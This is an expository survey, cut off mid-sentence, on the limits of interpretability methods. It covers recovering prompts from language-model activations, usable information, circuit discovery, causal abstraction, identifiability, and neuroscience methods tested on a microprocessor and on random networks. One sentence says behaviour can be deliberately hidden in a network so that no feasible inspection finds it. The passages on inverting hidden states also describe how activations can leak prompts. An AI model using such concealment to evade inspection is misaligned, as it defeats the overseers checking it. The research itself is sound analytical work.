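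Random weights avoid collisions with probability one, or "almost surely", but collisions are still possible. For example, anyone can build a model that has them by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, but actual models use numbers with a limited number of digits, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. This matters most for long prompts. The final vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, which can hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the vector can hold at most about 3,900 tokens of arbitrary text. The model accepts prompts about thirty times as long, so many of them must share a final vector. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, and ordinary text needs fewer bits because it is more predictable.

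For actual models, the evidence has to come from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code through six language models and compared the final vectors in about five billion pairs. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. The closest two vectors in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. In two models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions for Llama and Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

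### Rebuilding the prompt from the activations

Even if only one prompt fits, it may still be hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm, SIPIT, that finds it using the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded activations at the first position. It then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way, and so on to the end.

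For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, although there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered every token of 100 such prompts from the small version of GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied another way to recover prompts from the same model's activations. Their program adjusts an artificial token vector until it reproduces the recorded activations, then looks for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. This rose to 97.5% when they doubled the number of search steps and checked 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000. Most of the errors involved common words such as "the" and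 "and", whose vectors lie close together, while names and digits rarely caused errors. SIPIT was more accurate on the same prompts and at least 27 times as fast.

Their method's errors are easy to detect. Running a recovered prompt through the model reproduces the recorded activations almost exactly if the prompt is right, and produces very different ones if it is wrong. A researcher can therefore confirm a recovered prompt without knowing the original, but has no equally simple way to check a claim about what an activation represents.

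Recovery is much harder from the last position alone. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from the vector at that position. The decoder identified about 5% of the tokens when the vector came from a transformer trained to predict the next token, hardly more than when it came from an untrained one. It identified 33.5% when the transformer had been trained to reproduce its input. The theorem suggests that the next-token transformer's vector also nearly always determines the passage, but no decoder of that size learned to reconstruct the passage from it.

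Noise can also prevent recovery. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) reports a program that recovered 94% of prompts from clean GPT-2 activations but none after Bell added suitable noise. Brain recordings are always noisy. Even without noise, the theorem would not guarantee recovery from them, because it covers only one kind of artificial network, which receives its whole input as a list of tokens.

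### Recovering the input is not enough

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This seems right for prompts of ordinary length, but it also means that a powerful enough decoder will always succeed. If the activations determine the prompt, they determine everything anyone could work out from the prompt, including whether it contains a prime number of vowels. A decoder could reconstruct the prompt and count the vowels, even though the model had never counted them.

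The theorem also covers an untrained network. Its random weights preserve every prompt, but it has learned nothing about language or the world, and few people would say that it represents Paris as a city. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends the result to the probabilities that a model gives to the possible next tokens. If recovering the prompt were enough to recover a model's representations, researchers could use these probabilities alone and would not need to examine the model's internal activity.

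Someone studying a language model usually has the prompt already and wants to know how the model processes it, for example whether it represents a question as a trick. Similarly, in a study of human vision, a camera beside a volunteer's head could record everything in front of her, but not what she noticed or how she interpreted it.

### Fourteen functions of two units

A small example shows why decoding can't identify what a system represents. Suppose that two units, A and B, are each on or off with equal probability, independently of each other. Together they carry two bits of information and have four possible states. A yes-or-no function gives an answer for each state, so there are $2^4 = 16$ such functions. Two of them give the same answer for every state, which leaves 14 that distinguish between states.

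| Number of states with the answer "yes" | Functions | Examples | Functions a linear decoder can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | both units are on | 4 |
| Two | 6 | A is on; A and B differ | 4 |
| Three | 4 | at least one unit is on | 4 |
| Total | 14 | | 12 |

An unrestricted decoder can compute all 14 by looking up the answer for each state. A linear decoder outputs "yes" when a weighted sum $w_A a + w_B b$ exceeds some threshold $c$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if the corresponding unit is on and 0 if it is off. It cannot compute whether the units differ. It would need $w_A > c$ and $w_B > c$ to output "yes" when only one unit is on, and $0 \le c$ and $w_A + w_B \le c$ to output "no" when both are off or both are on. But the first three conditions imply $w_A + w_B > 2c \ge c$, which contradicts the last one. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that it cannot compute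 whether the units match.

Now suppose that A and B are smoke detectors in the same room. In one building they are wired to an alarm that sounds when both are on. In another they are wired to a fault light that comes on when they differ, because one of them must be broken. Recordings from A and B could be identical in the two buildings, and all 14 functions would be decodable in both, so the recordings would not show which function each system uses. To find out, an engineer would have to trace the wires or switch one detector on and watch what happens. A linear decoder would do even worse in the second building, because it cannot decode whether A and B differ, which is the only function used there.

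The problem gets worse in larger systems, because $n$ on-off units have $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions. Ten units have about $10^{308}$, although they carry only ten bits. A less detailed recording shortens the list of functions but doesn't solve the problem. If the engineer knew only how many detectors were on, she could compute 6 of the 14 functions, but she still couldn't tell which one the building used.

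### Information relative to a decoder

Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so encrypting a file need not reduce it. Xu and colleagues define a quantity that depends on what an observer can compute. They choose a family of decoders $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones, and ask how well the best of them can predict $Y$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

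Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the true value $y$ given the recording $x$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the best score the same family can achieve without a recording. The difference $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible decoder, $I_{\mathcal V}$ equals Shannon's mutual information.

The two detectors carry one bit of Shannon information about whether they differ. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear decoders, the usable information is zero, because the best linear decoder gives both answers a 50% chance every time. Adding a third unit, C, which turns on only when A and B are both on, raises the usable information to one bit. A linear decoder can then use the sum $a + b - 2c$, where $c$ here is the state of C, which is 1 when the detectors differ and 0 when they match. The Shannon information does not change, because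 C depends entirely on A and B.

Computation can therefore increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The brain may do the same with signals from the retina. Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon information, which is very hard to estimate from samples of high-dimensional activity. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error in estimating usable information, provided that the family of decoders is not too complex.

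*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats usable information as a measure of what later models can use. This is closer to what researchers want than Shannon's measure if the decoders resemble the system's own later stages. But a system may not use everything it could. In both buildings, a linear decoder can extract a full bit about whether detector A is on, yet neither building responds to that fact alone. Widening $\mathcal{V}$ will pick up more functions that the system ignores, while narrowing it may exclude some that the system needs.

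### How hard it is to find what a system uses

Someone with full access to a network can also intervene, for example by removing units. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of units that can produce some behaviour without the rest. Testing one proposed circuit is easy, but there may be a huge number to test. There are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 1,000.

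Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is NP-complete to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces a multilayer perceptron's output on a single input. Multilayer perceptrons are simple networks that also form part of every layer in a standard language model. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out every input on which it might fail.

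Algorithms can quickly solve some related tasks, such as listing the units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, or testing the effect of each unit separately. They can also quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one unit known to be essential, for example by removing units one at a time until the behaviour breaks and then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular circuit-finding program does something similar, which would explain why it produces interesting circuits that often contain unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues this work with automated methods that have provable guarantees.

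Proving that something does not matter can also be hard. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) considers whether one input to a system could be removed without ever changing its decisions. A single counterexample would show that the input matters, but in general there is probably no short proof that it never does. One program classified handwritten digits from 16 blocks of each image. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its answers on 510 test images, but fifteen were needed to reproduce them on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Anyone who relied on the test images would have dismissed four blocks that the program sometimes uses.

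These results set a practical limit that faster computers and better recordings would hardly change. In principle, an observer with unlimited computing power could still test every circuit, because a finite network has finitely many. The same practical limit seems to apply to brains. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that understanding a brain's circuits would remain computationally hard even if neuroscientists overcame many of their other obstacles.

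The proofs concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to understand. Much of the difficulty also comes from looking for the smallest circuit. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit for its own behaviour, but identifying it as one explains little. However, cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can deliberately hide behaviour in some kinds of network so that no feasible inspection would find it.

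Simas could check the digit classifier on every possible input only because it was a decision tree, whose branches sort the inputs into blocks that can be compared directly. Researchers would need to find comparable structure in a trained neural network to do the same. Adolfi and colleagues accept that such structure might exist, but think the evidence so far is against it.

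## Mathematical results on whether there is one correct description

An observer with unlimited computing power could test every possible explanation of a network, but more than one might pass. Suppose that a network receives the states of four lights, each on or off, and outputs "yes" when an even number are on. It might check whether lights 1 and 2 match and whether lights 3 and 4 match, then output "yes" if the two results agree. Or it might compare 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 instead. Both algorithms give the right answer for all 16 inputs, so the observer cannot tell from the network's answers which one it uses, if either.

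Statisticians call something identifiable if the available evidence fixes it uniquely. In this example, the answers identify the function the network computes, but not the steps it uses. Evidence can also identify something up to certain differences. For example, a surveyor who knows only the distances between towns can draw a map that is correct except that it may be rotated or reflected, which is enough for many purposes.

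### Causal abstraction

To choose between the two algorithms, a researcher must look inside the network. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The network passes if changing its internal states has the effects that the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this test with a small hand-built network that performs the lights task.

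The test starts with an algorithm written as variables and rules. In the adjacent-pairs algorithm, $B_1$ records whether lights 1 and 2 match, $B_2$ records whether lights 3 and 4 match, and the output is "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

The researcher then needs a map from the network's states to these variables. Two of the hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

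where $x_1$ is 1 if light 1 is on and 0 if it is off. Both units are zero when the lights match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The map therefore sets $B_1$ to "yes" when $h_1 = h_2$. Two other units do the same job for lights 3 and 4.

Next she runs the network with all four lights on, runs it again with only light 2 off, and copies $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the second run into the first. According to the algorithm, $B_1$ is now "no" and $B_2$ is still "yes", so the output should change from "yes" to "no". This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

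The hand-built network scores 100% for the adjacent-pairs algorithm, but the alternate-pairs algorithm fails. The hidden units are all zero when every light is off and also when only lights 1 and 2 are on. Lights 1 and 3 match in the first case but not the second, so under the alternate-pairs algorithm, swapping in the result of that comparison should change the output. But the swap only replaces zeros with zeros. The algorithm fails under every choice of map because the hidden units don't preserve whether lights 1 and 3 match.

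Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Researchers therefore convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

They usually find $\phi$ by training it until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. In an earlier study, Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to compare pairs of objects. They could not find the algorithm's variables in separate groups of units, but they found them once they allowed $\phi$ to rotate the coordinates. Rotation is a linear map, which means each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

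### Removing the limit on the map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They prove a theorem under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer is injective, so no information about the input is lost.
- From every layer, the network can still reach each possible output, given the right state.
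- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that makes every swap succeed. The swaps can use only states that come from real inputs or from other such swaps. Both algorithms for the four lights would therefore score 100% on a network that met the assumptions. The hand-built network avoided this only because its hidden units lose information. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models keep the information in their prompts, which helps anyone who wants to recover an input but also means that the models lack this protection against rival explanations.

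The proof constructs $\phi$ as a kind of lookup table. The inputs form a list, so the states a layer reaches can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A coordinate can take any real value, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so $\phi$ can give each state a different value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole state, and someone who knew the table could work out any variable in the algorithm from a single coordinate.

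After a researcher swaps a coordinate, it holds the serial number of one state while the others hold that of another. This combination usually does not occur in an ordinary run, so nothing yet determines which network state $\phi^{-1}$ should convert it into. Sutter and colleagues work out what the algorithm would answer and assign the combination to an unused state from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption ensures there are enough such states for every combination to have its own.

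The alignment map therefore performs the algorithm's computation itself, rather than finding it in the network.

### Scores on untrained networks

A perfect map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. They used a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. Scores for linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons were no longer accessible there, but nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

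They then tested Pythia, a family of language models built for research. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation was "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. In the model with 410 million parameters, a sufficiently complex map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, so these experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases it covers, and they show why researchers need untrained networks as controls.

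For an algorithm that copies the first object before doing anything else, however, the scores stayed around 50% whichever kind of map the researchers used. Further experiments suggested that the states contained the necessary information but the map was not powerful enough to use it. In the language task, the maps also failed when the test prompts contained names that had not appeared in training, apparently because they had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

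Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores in another way, but if they allow every map, they can confirm almost any algorithm. How much linear maps miss in practice is uncertain. One study found that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues cite this and other results as strong evidence against purely linear storage. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same study, but knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

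### Which maps to allow

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that on a loose definition of computing, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system carries out a computation only if its parts also have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its maps preserve causal relations.

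They are willing to accept its conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map, however strange, makes the interventions match, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

They give an example that fits the four lights. A circuit has one unit, $D_1$, that records whether lights 1 and 2 match, and another, $D_2$, that computes the final answer directly from all four lights. No unit records whether lights 3 and 4 match, but they match exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. An invertible map can therefore relabel the circuit so that it implements the adjacent-pairs algorithm. But to set $B_1$ to "no", an experimenter has to set $D_1$ to "no" and also rewire $D_2$ to compute whether lights 3 and 4 differ. Many people would feel that the circuit does not really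 follow the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this feeling is about what makes a good explanation.

A good explanation, on their account, predicts what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. Suppose we think a child judges whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results. We should then expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. They therefore argue that researchers should prefer maps that use states "native to how the system works", since other maps are unlikely to hold for unfamiliar inputs. They mention a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. But they do not propose linearity as a general rule, and expect the right restriction to vary between tasks and between brains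 and artificial networks.

This gives researchers a useful test, which the maps that failed on new names would not pass. The maps that the theorem guarantees were also hard to learn, but only for some algorithms.

In principle, however, the proposal still allows more than one map. The map in the proof works for every input on the list, so testing more of those inputs would never rule it out. If the researcher extended the list, the theorem guarantees that another map would work for the longer one. Further training is a harder test because it changes the network but not the map, though more than one map might pass that test too. The main objection to the lookup table is that nobody could learn it from a sample or describe it briefly. This is a sensible reason to reject it, but it rests on a preference for simple maps, and the data do not determine how simple a map must be.

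### Many explanations of small networks

Even a strict rule about maps might leave several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate candidate explanations, and found many that passed the usual tests. Sutter and colleagues summarise the results as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

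Redundancy alone can produce many explanations. Suppose three hidden units each turn on when lights 1 and 2 match, and three others each turn on when lights 3 and 4 match. The later units need only one working unit from each trio. Each trio has seven non-empty subsets, so $7 \times 7 = 49$ combinations are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. Nine of these contain only two units, so choosing the smallest circuit would still leave nine candidates. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers often show that a circuit can produce a behaviour and then describe it as *the* mechanism. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

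Some of these explanations are compatible. All 49 circuits carry out the same algorithm, so a researcher could report the redundancy. Algorithms can also differ only in their level of detail. One that Sutter and colleagues tested computes both comparisons separately, while another computes the left-hand comparison and combines it with the remaining inputs in a single step. The shorter algorithm leaves out a variable but does not contradict the longer one. The adjacent-pairs and alternate-pairs algorithms do conflict, because the network would make different comparisons under each.

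### When the underlying variables can be recovered

Other mathematicians have looked for conditions under which only one description is correct. They usually study latent variables, the hidden quantities that produce the data. For example, the latent variables behind a sound recording might be the loudness of the speech and of the music.

Joshi and colleagues show why such variables are not identifiable by default. An autoencoder consists of a function $r$ that turns the data $x$ into a set of numbers and a function $q$ that rebuilds the data from them. For any invertible function $a$,

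$$\|x - q(r(x))\|^2 = \|x - (q \circ a)\big((a^{-1} \circ r)(x)\big)\|^2$$

because $a^{-1}$ and $a$ cancel out. If one autoencoder stores the loudness of speech, $s$, and of music, $m$, another could store $s+m$ and $s-m$ and rebuild the recording equally well. Choosing between them requires some further assumption.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a network trained to classify data will recover the latent variables. In their model, a fixed invertible function scrambles the latent variables $z$ to produce the input. The network turns the input into $m$ activations, $h(z)$, and a linear readout $U$ turns these into label probabilities. They assume that the true probabilities depend on weighted sums of the latent variables, $W^*z$. Let $n'$ be the number of independent weighted sums that affect these probabilities.

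If $m \ge n'$, every network that achieves the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*$$

The readout uses only $Az$, so $\nu(z)$ can be anything. Because $Az$ is a linear mixture of the latent variables, training has undone the scrambling, but it may have produced mixtures such as $s+m$ and $s-m$.

If $m < n'$, the best network is generally nonlinear, and its activations do not recover the latent variables up to a linear mixture. In simulations with $n' = 8$, a nonlinear network did better than a linear one when both had two, four or six activations, but both had almost no error with eight or ten. It is unclear which case applies to a large language model, because nobody knows how many independent factors affect its next word.

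Recovering each latent variable separately requires more assumptions. Zhou and Klindt prove that a network separates the variables when it has exactly as many activations as latent variables, and the activations are non-negative and as small as possible. The latent variables must also follow a particular non-negative distribution for each label. Each unit then represents one latent variable, and only the order and scales of the units remain undetermined. This might explain why some neurons in the human brain respond to one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. In simulations, networks learned one variable per unit only when both the latent variables and the activations were non-negative, and they did so slowly.

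Sparsity can also narrow the possible descriptions to one. Suppose three latent variables contribute to two activations in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The activations $(2,2)$ could mean that the third variable equals 2, or that the other two both equal 2. If only one variable can be active at a time, the third must equal 2.

Suppose that at most $k$ latent variables are active at once and that any $2k$ of the latent variables' directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two different settings $z$ and $z'$ produced the same activations, then $A(z - z') = 0$. But $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so this would contradict the independence of the directions. Therefore, only one such sparse setting can produce a given set of activations, even when there are more latent variables than activations. Zhou and Klindt show that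 if the true relationship between latent variables and labels has this property, a network with enough activations has it too.

They see this as a possible explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders. But the calculation requires knowing the directions, which a sparse autoencoder has to learn. Joshi and colleagues point out that several dictionaries may score similarly on the autoencoders' training objective.

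### Agreement between networks

Zhou and Klindt's theorems concern networks that have found the best possible solution. An auditor may be studying a network that has made mistakes, and would want to know what it represents even if it represents the world incorrectly.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agreement and correctness. Representations are statistically identifiable if training the model again would produce the same ones up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if they match the true latent variables. Models from repeated training runs can therefore agree with each other without matching the true latent variables.

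They prove that if separately trained copies of a model compute the same outputs, the activations in their intermediate layers also match, up to rotation, reflection and a shift, to within an error of

$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L + L^2}\,\Delta$$

Here $1+L$ limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink small distances, and $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ is zero and so is the error. But the error bound rises quickly with $L$, because the square root is about 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01 and about 0.46 when $L$ is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on $L$ is hard to test, although some common training techniques seem to keep distortion low.

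Independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity. It searches for directions along which the activations vary independently of one another. If it works well, the copies will differ only in the order and signs of these directions, apart from a small error. None of this requires a strong assumption about the world, but to show that the directions match the true latent variables, Nelson and colleagues have to assume something about how the world produced the data.

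### A class of equivalent descriptions

Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability should be understood as finding an equivalence class, the set of descriptions that fit the evidence equally well, rather than the one true inventory of a model's contents. This resembles Quine's view of translation, but here researchers can sometimes specify mathematically exactly how the descriptions may differ.

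How precisely the latent variables must be identified depends on the purpose. Classifying activations with a linear decoder requires knowing the variables only up to a linear mixture, because a weighted sum of the variables is also a weighted sum of the mixtures. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour requires finding the right group of directions, but not each variable within it. Editing one piece of knowledge without changing the rest requires the individual variables.

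New kinds of experiment can make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet will show which is which. Similarly, swapping states can separate algorithms that give identical answers.

Even with perfect recordings and unlimited experiments, a researcher would therefore be left with descriptions that no experiment could tell apart. To choose one, she has to add assumptions about how complicated an alignment map may be. If she wants to recover the latent variables, she also has to make assumptions about them, such as that few are active at once or that they vary independently.

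A researcher can test such assumptions only indirectly. To find out how many latent variables are active at once, she would have to know what they are. Sutter and colleagues had a similar problem with linearity. As the largest Pythia model they tested learned its task, the linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex nonlinear map scored highly from the start. This inclined them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but they could not justify the inference formally. More data would also not show the researcher which differences between descriptions matter, because that depends on whether she wants to classify the model's states, steer its behaviour or change one fact it stores.

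## Tests on systems whose workings are known

When researchers use a method to conclude that some neurons represent faces, or that a feature in a language model represents flattery, they have no known answer to compare the result with. They have to judge the method by indirect signs, such as whether it predicts new recordings or gives results that people find easy to interpret. A method can do well on these and still be wrong. To check it properly, researchers need a system that someone designed, or data generated by a known process.

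### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran such a test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. Jonas and Kording used a simulation built from these connections, so they could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They chose three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the behaviours to study, and simulated ten seconds of each as it started up, with nobody playing.

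Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers, which store one byte each. The circuit that adds is built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether popular neuroscience methods would produce anything like this description.

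"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and checking whether each of three video games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference. It would be a mistake to call those that stopped only *Donkey Kong* "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because no transistor is specific to a game. The transistors are parts of general components such as adders, and the games' instructions come from memory. The lesions correctly identified transistors that a game needs, but did not show what those transistors do.

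Neuroscientists also plot a neuron's tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a spike whenever a transistor switched on, and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The correlation probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity differed between stages of the game.

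Jonas and Kording's attempts to work out the chip's connections gave some true results and some false ones. An algorithm sorted some of the transistors into several types according to their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but it missed the influence in the other direction when the chip was running the game *Pitfall*. When they averaged activity over patches of the chip, as an fMRI voxel does with brain tissue, they found rhythms much like those in brains. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products that explain little about the computation.

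Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns over time, and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them does not explain how the chip adds two numbers. The list of known signals also helped the researchers, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

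### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain than on the chip, although they list many differences between the two. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. The researchers argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has few parts, it always responds to the same input in the same way, and they could record or change anything in it. Brains also have rhythms, and parts whose response to the same input can change.

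This reply is convincing about size and noise but less so about specialisation. A general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every game, so a search for parts devoted to one game will fail. Parts of the brain may be devoted to one kind of task, and Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is much more specialised than the chip. Their study therefore shows that the methods can produce misleading results from perfect recordings, but not how often they do so in neuroscience.

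The experiments could have been less crude. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have told them more if they had made the processor repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. Neuroscientists do try to isolate one operation, but they face the difficulties that Aguirre described. They also have to guess what to search for, and the number of possible models of the brain is enormous.

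Even a complete account of the circuits would leave out what the stored numbers represent. A 3 in a register might be the number of lives a player has left or a position on the screen, depending on the game's program.

### Decimal features of a binary code

A tuned transistor can carry information that the chip does not use in the way its tuning suggests. Encoding models, which predict brain activity from chosen features of a stimulus, can mislead in a similar way. In a 2016 study, Fernandino and colleagues used ratings of words for colour, motion, sound, shape and action to predict the brain activity that new words would produce. They did so with 61% accuracy, which was better than chance, and suggested that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor features.

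A simulation with two number systems shows why this does not follow. The researchers treated the 17 binary digits of each whole number from 0 to 99,999 as the activity of 17 voxels, and used the number's five decimal digits as features. They fitted a linear model to 90% of the numbers and used it to predict the binary patterns of the other 10,000. They then ranked the actual patterns by their similarity to each prediction. On average, the correct pattern ranked above about 70% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

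The simulated voxels contain no decimal digits, but the predictions work because the two codes are systematically related. For example, the first of the 17 binary digits is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards and 0 for smaller ones, so it must be 1 if the first decimal digit is 7 or more and 0 if it is 5 or less. A successful encoding model therefore shows that the brain's code is systematically related to the chosen features, but not that the brain uses them.

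Comparing several sets of features would help if someone thought to include binary ones. A model with binary features would predict every pattern perfectly and easily beat the decimal model. But the comparison works only if the models are simple. The decimal digits determine the number, so a sufficiently flexible model could also predict every binary pattern perfectly from them, much as unrestricted alignment maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

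### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the task. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains, the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 voxels and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, she should expect about 500 false discoveries.

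A network with random weights is the closest equivalent of a dead salmon in AI. It has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong. Many methods still give plausible explanations of such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists examples involving probes, circuit discovery, causal abstraction and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly affected the output. It also cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) as evidence that sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in random networks.

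Some of these results are flukes that a correction for multiple tests would remove, but others are not. Random weights usually preserve the input, so a probe can detect positive and negative words in a film review even though the network has not learned to compute the sentiment.

The paper proposes testing the result against a null hypothesis, which here is that a randomised network would do as well. Suppose a probe scores $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network. The researcher randomises the weights $B$ times, trains a new probe each time and records the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. She then computes

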